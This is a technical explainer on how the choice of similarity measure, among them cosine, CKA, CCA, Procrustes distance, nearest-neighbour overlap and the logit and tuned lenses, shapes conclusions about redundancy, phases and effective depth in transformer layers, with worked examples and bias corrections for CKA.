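# How the choice of representational similarity measure changes conclusions about transformer depth

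## What it means to compare the layers of a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, passes its input through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. Researchers compare these layers to learn how a model uses its depth, but different measures can give different answers about the same layer. Layer 16 of the open language model OLMo barely changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it, so it gets a low relevance score when the score is based on cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). But *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing that one layer reduced accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets, on a scale where chance performance is zero.

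### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds two updates to that vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the output of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own.

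Write $h_l$ for a token's vector as it enters layer $l$, also known as its hidden state. In the common "pre-layernorm" design, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out for the Llama and Qwen models, one layer does the following:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \quad m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \quad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

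Norm rescales each vector to a standard size before the sublayer uses it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the output head, a matrix that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because of the final normalisation, the prediction depends heavily on the last vector's direction and hardly at all on its length.

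Each layer adds its update to the stream, so if the update is short relative to the stream, $h_{l+1}$ will resemble $h_l$ whatever the layer computed. Updates do tend to become relatively short. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows faster than the updates, whose relative size drops sharply around the middle of the network. High similarity between neighbouring hidden states is therefore the default in these models.

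### What goes into the comparison

Most measures take a representation matrix as input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define it as an $N \times D$ matrix in which each row is the vector of length $D$ that a given layer produces for one of $N$ fixed inputs. Each layer has its own matrix, built from the same inputs in the same order.

A text passage has many tokens, each with its own vector at each layer, so comparing layers requires choosing which tokens to use and how to combine them. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, use only the token in each input from which the model makes its prediction. Hinostroza and colleagues compute a cosine at every token, average within each text and then average over texts. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) also averages token by token,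 using the vectors that enter each layer. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, average the vectors themselves, so that each of their 10,000 passages of educational web text contributes a single mean vector. Unlike averaging cosines, this lets a few very long vectors dominate the mean.

Many language models develop an enormous vector at the first token position; in Llama-3.1-8B its length grows by a factor of 310 at layer 2. Gahtan and colleagues compared sixteen models with an idealised network in which no layer's update resembles any other's. In fifteen models the layers looked more alike than in this reference case, and in Gemma-3-12B they looked less alike. When the researchers gave every token vector the same length before averaging, the layers of Gemma-3-12B also looked more alike than in the reference case, so the model's apparent difference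 came at least partly from the averaging.

The choice of texts varies just as much. Csordás and colleagues ran their main experiments on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, because they expected mathematics to be the most sensitive to disturbance. A similarity score describes a network on particular data, so it seems unwise to assume that it holds for other data without checking.

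### Next layer, last layer, every layer

With the vectors in hand, a researcher still has to choose which layers to set against which.

Comparing each layer with the next gives one number per layer. The relevance score in the OLMo example, which is one minus the cosine between a layer's input and its output, is a measure of this type. It is very quick to compute, which explains much of its popularity. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, scoring by cosine took about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for measuring the accuracy lost with each removal.

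Small changes between neighbouring layers can still add up to a large one, and similarity scores between neighbours don't show whether they do. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between neighbouring layers from layer 23 to layer 28 of one model. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees. Five turns of that size in the same direction would leave the residual stream at a right angle to where it began, but if the turns cancelled out, it would end up where it started.

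Comparing each layer with the last gives a curve that shows how the residual stream approaches its final state. Jiang and colleagues compute this curve from the hidden states, using cosine similarity. Csordás and colleagues compute it from decoded predictions. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's own output head to an intermediate layer, and then measure how far the resulting probabilities are from the final ones using KL divergence. Both methods take the last layer as the standard, so they can miss work in an early layer that later tokens rely on but that leaves little trace in the current token's final vector.

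Comparing every layer with every other gives a layer similarity heatmap, a square grid with one cell per pair. A 32-layer model has 496 distinct pairs. The grid includes the comparisons from the other two designs, with neighbouring layers next to the diagonal and comparisons with the last layer along one edge. It can also show whole regions of similar layers. Jiang and colleagues trained the same small image classifier, DeiT-S, on two datasets and got different patterns, so the architecture alone evidently did not determine the result. On CIFAR-10, the upper layers formed a plateau of high similarity, which they read as a sign of redundancy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, similarity fell off quickly away from the diagonal across the whole network.

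### From similarity to claims about depth

The main conclusions researchers draw from these comparisons are that a layer is redundant, that processing falls into phases, that the model uses only part of its depth, and that a prediction has settled by some layer. These conclusions are about function, meaning what the network computes and what would happen to its output if something changed. Cosine similarity and CKA (centered kernel alignment, which scores how much two layers agree on the similarities between inputs) depend only on geometry, the lengths and angles of recorded vectors.

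Klabunde and colleagues argue that one cannot generally expect geometric and functional measures to correlate. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks can also produce the same outputs through different representations. A measure may also ignore a difference that affects later computation. For example, CKA treats a rotated copy of a layer's vectors as identical to the original, but the next layer, with unchanged weights, could produce quite different outputs from the rotated copy.

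#### Redundant layers

Calling a layer redundant means predicting that the model would do about as well without it. Vectors recorded from the intact model don't show what happens when the layer is removed, so basing this prediction on them requires assuming that a small change to the residual stream has a small effect on the output. Recent work often takes this for granted. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* classifies its high-cosine layers as "idle". *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) treats cosine as a reliable indicator of whether a layer performs a meaningful transformation. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on merging layers to compress models, describes CKA as capturing "functional equivalence".

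The geometry gives reason to doubt the "idle" label, because a layer can add a lot of new information while its input and output remain similar. If a layer adds an update at right angles to the stream, with a third of the stream's length, the cosine between input and output is still about 0.95. Later layers may also amplify a much smaller change. Other papers interpret similarity more carefully. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* treats high similarity only as overlap between hidden representations, and *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), on transformers for 3D vision, notes that similar representations do not by themselves establish functional redundancy.

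Even the functional claim is ambiguous. Garcia (2026) points out in *No Free Swap* that calling layers "equivalent" can mean that one can replace the other, that they can trade places, that the model can do without them, or that their weights can be averaged. These tests may disagree with each other and with measures of similarity. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer chosen by CKA (layer 7) raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Deleting the layer chosen by how little the output changed when two layers traded places (layer 17) raised it by only 2.5%.

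Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence between layers directly. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the updates that an earlier and a later layer compute, then

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

is the change in the later layer's update due to the earlier layer having acted. When $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, the later layer would have added the same thing either way. Across seven models, pairs with higher CKA tended to have weaker dependence relative to the size of the later layer's update, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. So the geometry does carry functional information, and in the Pythia family of models it was a decent guide to pruning: blocks of layers with high CKA were usually much cheaper to remove than blocks with low CKA.

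In Amber-7B, CKA was a bad guide to which layers could be removed with little damage. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.0. Removing the two, three or four consecutive layers with the highest CKA raised it to 55.7, 32.1 and 49.9, while removing the blocks with the lowest CKA raised it to only 26.9, 25.7 and 34.8. This happened even though CKA had a moderate correlation with dependence in this model (−0.48). One reason Kim and Lim give is that a layer can depend little on its neighbours and still make a large contribution of its own.

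#### Phases

If a transformer processes its input in phases, layers in one stretch do a different kind of work from layers in another. A sharp edge in a heatmap or a kink in a curve may mark a boundary between phases, but it does not show what the layers on either side do.

Csordás and colleagues first measured the cosine between each layer's update and the existing stream. Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, it changes from mostly negative (the update partly erases what is there) to positive (the update reinforces it). They took this as a sign of a possible phase change and tested for one by skipping layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of later layers and almost none on later tokens, though these layers mattered as much as the early ones for the current prediction. They interpret these results, mainly those from skipping layers, as evidence that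 the first half integrates information and the second half refines the current prediction.

#### Used and unused depth

They concluded from the same results that current models underuse their second half. They mean that the late layers, though important for the output, build little on one another. Other authors use "underuse" differently, and "effective depth", the usual name for an estimate of how many layers do distinct work, has several definitions.

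The one in Gahtan and colleagues works out to 1 divided by the average cell of the CKA heatmap, diagonal included. With $L$ layers it runs from 1, if all of them look identical, to $L$, if no two look alike. The 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B gets about 1.5. It is tempting to infer that the model wastes thirty layers, and a short calculation shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose every layer adds an update with the same spread and no relation to any other update. After layer 20 the stream contains the ten updates it had after layer 10, plus ten more, and the CKA between the two is 10/20. For layers $l < m$ in general it is $l/m$. Averaged over the grid this comes to slightly more than one half, so that

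$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1} < 2$$

for a network of any depth in which no layer repeats another. The figure to hold against Llama's 1.5 is therefore 1.94, and the remaining gap mostly reflects updates that correlate with each other. Training turns out to matter surprisingly little to the overall scale: as a share of total depth, OLMo-2-7B scores 0.037 after training and 0.036 with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing for its layers to do, so a number that hardly separates the two cannot be a count of the layers in use.

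#### Settled predictions

A prediction has settled at some layer if the layers above it no longer change the answer. Jiang and colleagues study one version of this, called a saturation event, in which the model's final top choice ranks first at some layer and at every layer after it. Detecting a saturation event requires applying the output head to the hidden states. The result is closer to a measure of function than a cosine between hidden states is, because a probability for a given word means the same thing at every layer.

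A prediction decoded from an intermediate layer is hypothetical, because the model ordinarily applies its head only after the last layer. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer and used a head trained on the final layer's vectors. Different aspects of the prediction can also settle at different layers. The top word may stay fixed while its probability keeps climbing, which is why Csordás and colleagues track both the KL divergence from the final distribution and the overlap in the five most likely tokens.

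## The measures and what each one ignores

One layer's vectors can be a rotated, stretched or shifted copy of another layer's, or they can arrange the inputs in a new pattern. Each similarity measure has invariances, which are changes to the representations that don't affect its value. Two measures with different invariances can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of layers.

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the representation matrices of two layers. Each matrix has one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $p$ dimensions, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for input $i$. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes.

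### Sample-wise cosine similarity

$$\cos(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Sample-wise cosine similarity takes the cosine of the angle between an input's vectors at two layers, then averages over inputs. The result runs from −1 to 1. Unlike the other geometric measures, it never compares two inputs with each other. It makes sense only if both layers use the same coordinates, so that dimension 7 means much the same thing at layer 10 and at layer 20. The residual stream gives some reason to expect this, since every layer adds to the same running vector.

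Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so doubling every vector at one layer has no effect. But it does not subtract the average vector, so if all inputs share a large component at both layers, the cosine will be high for that reason alone.

### Linear CKA

To compute CKA, one first centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean. The $n \times n$ table $XX^T$ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs at the first layer, and $YY^T$ holds the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

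$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^T, YY^T \rangle}{\|XX^T\|_F\,\|YY^T\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^TX\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks. The second form gives the same number and takes less computation when there are more inputs than dimensions. Up to a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

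Another way to write CKA shows what dominates it. Let $u_i$ be the principal components of the first layer (unit vectors that give each component's pattern across the inputs) and $\lambda_i$ their variances, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the second layer. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

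A component with ten times the variance of another in both layers counts a hundred times as much toward the similarity score. A few high-variance directions or extreme inputs can therefore determine the score.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one linear combination of the first layer's dimensions and one of the second layer's whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the dimensions run out:

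$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa,\, Yb), \qquad \text{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

Some papers average the squares $\rho_i^2$ instead. A correlation does not depend on scale, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the one with the most variance. If we set every $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ to one in the sum in the last CKA formula and divide the total by $p$, we get the mean of the squares.

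That equal weighting is a problem if the weak directions are mostly noise. SVCCA deals with it by running a principal component analysis on each layer first, keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance (usually 99%) and applying CCA to what remains. PWCCA keeps all the correlations but weights them:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j} |\langle X a_i,\ X_{\cdot j}\rangle|$$

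Here $a_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th combination and $X_{\cdot j}$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. PWCCA gives a correlation more weight if its combination accounts for more of the first layer. These correlation weights come only from the first layer, so swapping the two layers can change the result. PWCCA is also closely related to linear regression, since Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the inner products in the weights makes the formula equal the share of the first layer's variance that a regression on the second layer explains.

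### Procrustes distance

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^TY\|_*}$$

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections $Q$, so the distance is the misfit that remains after aligning the first cloud of points as closely as possible with the second. If both matrices have unit Frobenius norm, the squared distance is $2 - 2\|X^TY\|_*$ and ranges from 0 to 2.

The numerator of CKA uses the same product of $X$ and $Y$ but sums its squared singular values, while Procrustes distance sums the singular values themselves. Weak shared directions therefore count for more in Procrustes distance. Klabunde and colleagues define Procrustes distance without centring or scaling the matrices, so papers that do one or both can report different numbers under the same name.

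### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

$$\text{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

$N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ at the first layer. With $k = 10$, if six of input $i$'s neighbours are the same at both layers, it contributes 0.6. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything beyond the $k$-th. The user has to choose $k$ and how to measure closeness, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine. The choice between these matters in the example that follows.

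### Four points by hand

Layer A has two dimensions and places four inputs at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The table compares A with a copy rotated by 90 degrees and with a copy whose second coordinate is four times as large. In the last row, both A and the stretched copy have (20, 0) added to every point. The Procrustes column gives the squared distance after centring and scaling to unit norm, and the neighbour column uses Euclidean distance with $k = 1$.

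| Layers compared | Cosine | CKA | CCA | Procrustes | 1-NN overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A rotated by 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and A stretched | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both of these, shifted by (20, 0) | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, a quarter turn puts every vector at a right angle to its original direction. The cosine between each vector and its rotated version is therefore zero, but the distances and inner products between inputs have not changed.

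In the second row, the point (2, 1) becomes (2, 4). The cosine between them is $(4 + 4)/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{20}) = 0.80$, and the other three points give the same value. For CKA, $Y^TX$ has 16 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $X^TX$ has 16 and 4, and $Y^TY$ has 16 and 64, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16^2 + 16^2}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{16^2+64^2}} = \frac{512}{1088} = 0.47$$

CKA drops because the inputs differ mainly in the first coordinate in A but mainly in the second in the stretched copy. CCA stays at 1 because each new coordinate is a multiple of the old one and so correlates with it perfectly. For Procrustes distance, the two singular values add up to 32 and the product of the matrix norms, $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{80}$, is 40, so the squared distance is $2 - 2 \times 32/40 = 0.40$. The nearest neighbour of (2, 1) in A is (2, −1), two units away. After stretching, those two points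 are eight units apart, and the nearest neighbour is the copy of (−2, 1), four units away. The nearest neighbour changes in the same way for all four inputs, so the overlap is zero.

Adding (20, 0) raises the cosine to 0.99, because all eight points now lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. A researcher relying on cosine would probably conclude that the second layer is nearly a copy of the first, even though every input has a new nearest neighbour.

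The other entries in the last row depend on choices that papers do not always report. Without centring, CKA rises from 0.47 to more than 0.99 and the squared Procrustes distance falls from 0.40 to 0.02. Picking neighbours by cosine instead of Euclidean distance raises the overlap from 0 to 1.

### What decoding adds

None of these measures involves the output head. The logit lens does, because it applies the head to the hidden state $h_l$ at an earlier layer. With $W_U$ for the head's matrix and Norm for the model's final normalisation, the formula is

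$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The scores then go through the usual softmax. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) explains that the head can decode a hidden state from an earlier layer as though it came from the last, because hidden states have the same shape at every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the updates of all the remaining layers to zero.

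To compare a decoded distribution $Q$ with the final one $P$, most papers use the KL divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. KL divergence is the average extra surprise from expecting $Q$ rather than $P$ when tokens follow $P$. It has no upper limit and grows very large if a token that is likely under $P$ has almost no probability under $Q$. JSD compares each distribution with their average $M$, which makes it symmetric and keeps it below ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

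#### The four points with a head

Suppose layer A is the last layer and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". For simplicity, there is no final normalisation. The head scores "yes" by the first coordinate and "no" by minus the first coordinate, so the point (2, 1) gives "yes" a probability of 0.98.

In the rotated copy, this input is at (−1, 2), and the probability of "yes" is only 0.12. The top token changes for two of the four inputs, and the KL divergence from A's distributions averages about 1.04 nats. CKA, CCA and nearest-neighbour overlap all scored these two layers as identical, and their Procrustes distance was zero. The rotation keeps the inputs' arrangement, but the head is fixed, so it now reads the wrong coordinate.

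With the stretched copy it is the other way round. Stretching changes only the second coordinate, which this head does not read, so the decoded distributions are exactly the same as before and the KL divergence is zero. CKA had fallen to 0.47. (With a final normalisation the stretch would lower the model's confidence, but it would not change any top token.)

The point (2, 1) and its rotated copy also show that KL divergence is asymmetric. It is 2.00 nats with A's distribution first and 3.18 nats with the copy's first, while the JSD is 0.46 nats in either order. KL also has no upper limit. Shifting A by (20, 0) makes every input decode to "yes". For the two inputs that used to decode to "no", the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted A is about 35 nats, while the JSD is 0.65 nats. A few cases like this could dominate an average over many tokens under KL but not under JSD, and a threshold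 chosen for one measure can't be used for the other.

A measure that compares decoded distributions doesn't need to ignore rotation, because each entry in a distribution has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores column order, as CKA does, would treat two outputs as equivalent even if they put all their probability on different classes.

#### When the head misreads a layer

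The fixed readout has a drawback too, because it leaves the cause of a high KL divergence unclear. At layer 10, for example, the model may not yet have computed its answer, or the layer may hold the answer in a form that the head cannot use because it was trained to read the last layer. On the passage that Belrose and colleagues use as an illustration, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

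They also tested whether the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its decoded probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the same average at the final layer. An unbiased lens would give a divergence of zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. So for some models, a logit-lens curve partly measures how badly the output head fits the earlier layers.

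The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned offset $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The offset stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix converts one layer's coordinates to those the head uses. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained each matrix and offset to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution, starting with $A_l$ as the identity and running 250 steps. The resulting predictions were much less biased and had lower perplexity at every layer.

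A trained readout might find information the model does not use. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next tokens, which removes some of the incentive to find such information. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most influence the tuned lens and erased them from the model's hidden states. Erasing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is decent evidence that the lens uses information the model relies on, but it does not show that the model has reached its prediction by that layer. The lens's linear map may combine information that the model combines only in later layers.

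The translators also show how the coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied the translator trained for one layer to another. The penalty was small for nearby layers and larger where the two layers' covariance matrices differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78). They compared covariance matrices by the cosine between their entries, much as CKA compares tables of inner products. But a covariance matrix pairs dimensions with dimensions, so a rotation changes it. The rotation of the four points lowers this covariance cosine from 1 to 0.47, while CKA remains at 1.

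### Invariances side by side

"Yes" in the table means that making the change to only one of the two layers leaves the value the same. The entries for geometric measures follow Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues, except those in the last column and those for sample-wise cosine, which follow from the definitions.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Common offset | Any invertible linear map | Changes the output head cannot see |
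|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise cosine | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut | No |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only with scaling to unit norm | Only with centring | No | No |
| Mutual k-NN | Yes | Yes | Yes with Euclidean distance, no with cosine | No | No |
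| KL or JSD, logit lens | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| KL or JSD, tuned lens retrained after the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Unlike the other CCA measures, PWCCA can change when the first of the two layers being compared is rotated, because its weights sum absolute values over that layer's columns and a rotation mixes those columns.

The logit lens ignores uniform scaling because the final normalisation removes a vector's length. In models whose normalisation also subtracts the mean across dimensions, it ignores a constant added to every dimension. It also ignores any change that raises all tokens' scores equally, because the softmax cancels it. Later layers can still use some of the information the lens ignores, such as a signal that affects which positions an attention layer attends to.

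The tuned lens behaves differently when it is retrained. Suppose a layer's vectors change from $h$ to $Mh + c$ for some invertible matrix $M$. Replacing $A_l$ by $A_lM^{-1}$ and $b_l$ by $b_l - A_lM^{-1}c$ gives exactly the same predictions. A perfectly trained tuned lens is therefore as invariant to invertible linear maps as CCA is, though actual training only approximates this. Retraining also changes the last column to "no", because the translator can move information from a direction the head does not use to one it does.

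#### Which invariances are worth having

Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, argued that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer could undo it. Multiplying a layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object that such maps affect training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They also find that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction carries information. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their large components and to a pair that match only in their small ones.

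In a translation transformer examined in one study, each sublayer multiplies every dimension by a learned factor before its attention or feed-forward step. After this scaling, CKA shows a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers resemble other feed-forward sublayers. The pattern recurs in every network trained for the study, but CCA cannot show it because CCA gives exactly the same values before and after the scaling.

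Whether a measure should ignore rotation is harder to decide. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should, because a network's axes are arbitrary when training begins, so two separately trained networks can't be expected to share them. But the layers of one transformer all work on the same residual stream, which is a reason to expect shared axes, and a measure that ignores rotation can miss a change that matters to later layers. The drift that Belrose and colleagues found suggests, however, that the axes stay only approximately the same over many layers. Sample-wise cosine, which is sensitive to rotation, can therefore be low for two layers that organise the inputs in the same way.

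### How many inputs are enough

The formulas so far measure similarity on a particular set of inputs. Researchers usually want to estimate it for text in general, and some of these measures give badly misleading values when there are too few inputs for the number of dimensions.

#### The floor under CKA

Two representations that have nothing to do with each other should have a CKA of zero. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the ordinary estimate on unrelated random matrices. With equal widths it reduces to

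$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{n + p + 1}$$

For 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions this is 0.80. It falls to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000.

This happens because of the diagonal of the inner-product table, which holds each input's inner product with itself. A random vector with 4,096 standard Gaussian entries has an inner product of about 4,096 with itself, but typically only about 64, positive or negative, with another such vector. The table for 1,000 inputs has 1,000 diagonal entries and 999,000 others, yet the diagonal entries make up 80% of the total when all the entries are squared and added up. The diagonal entries are also large and positive at every layer, so the two tables match on that 80% whatever the layers compute.

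The bias inflates CKA for partly similar layers as well as unrelated ones. If the vectors spread equally in all directions and the true CKA between two layers is $c$, the ordinary estimate is about $c + (1-c)\,p/(n+p)$. An earlier calculation put the CKA between layers 10 and 20 of an idealised network at 0.5. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs and $p = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the estimate would be 0.90. A heatmap whose true values run from 0 to 1 would show only values between 0.80 and 1, making the network look far more uniform than it is.

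Trained layers usually have a lower floor than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. For unequal variances $\lambda_i$, the same calculation replaces $p$ with $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$, an effective number of dimensions. If that number is 20, the floor for 1,000 inputs is only 0.02. Researchers who use the ordinary estimate should therefore report the effective number of dimensions, or at least check it.

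Murphy and colleagues tested how the number of dimensions affects ordinary CKA by comparing a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions with others that had between 10 and 250,000 dimensions. By their approximation, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71, and it did rise steeply in the experiment. They then compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, ordinary CKA barely changed.

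#### The corrected estimate

The remedy is to leave out the self-comparisons. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde H$ be the two inner-product tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) give it in *Centered Kernel Distance*, is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde H) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^T\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^T\tilde H\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^T\tilde K\tilde H\mathbf{1}\right]$$

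The first term sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, using only pairs of different inputs. The other two terms handle the centring without reintroducing the self-comparisons. Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with this estimator in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. It can range from −1 to 1, and in tests by Murphy and colleagues it was zero for random and for shuffled data.

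The formula needs at least four inputs, so the four points are just enough. The correction changes the CKA between A and its stretched copy from 0.47 to −0.04. Nearly all the agreement between those two layers came from comparing each point with itself. The corrected value is extremely noisy with so few inputs.

Removing the bias from HSIC does not completely remove it from CKA, because CKA is a ratio. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator when both the inputs and the dimensions are random samples, as when a neuroscientist records a few hundred neurons out of millions. In their proof, all neurons in one system respond in the same way, and a share $s$ of the neurons in the other system respond like them. The true CKA is then $s/\sqrt{2s^2 - 2s + 1}$, which is not a polynomial in $s$. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of neurons is a polynomial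 in $s$, so it cannot equal the true CKA over any range of $s$. The same argument works for squared Procrustes distance.

Results from that setting do not carry over directly to transformers. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, two sets of $p$ neurons are independent random samples from systems with the same true geometry, and the estimated CKA is $p/(n+p)$. This is the same formula as before, but here the true CKA is 1, so the value of 0.80 is too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also found that the usual debiased CKA can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned systems. Researchers who compare transformer layers have every dimension and sample only the inputs. In that case the uncorrected estimate is too high, and the usual correction is the right one.

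#### CCA, neighbours and Procrustes distance

CCA needs even more inputs. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map will turn its representation matrix into any other such matrix of the same size. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores invertible linear maps must then give all of these matrices the same score. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, CCA would normally be 1 for any two layers, related or not.

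Even when inputs somewhat outnumber dimensions, CCA gives unrelated layers a mean squared correlation of about $p/n$, which is 0.41 for 10,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Concentrated variance reduces this problem for CKA but not for CCA, which weights every direction equally. SVCCA avoids most of the problem by reducing the number of dimensions first, but this requires choosing a threshold.

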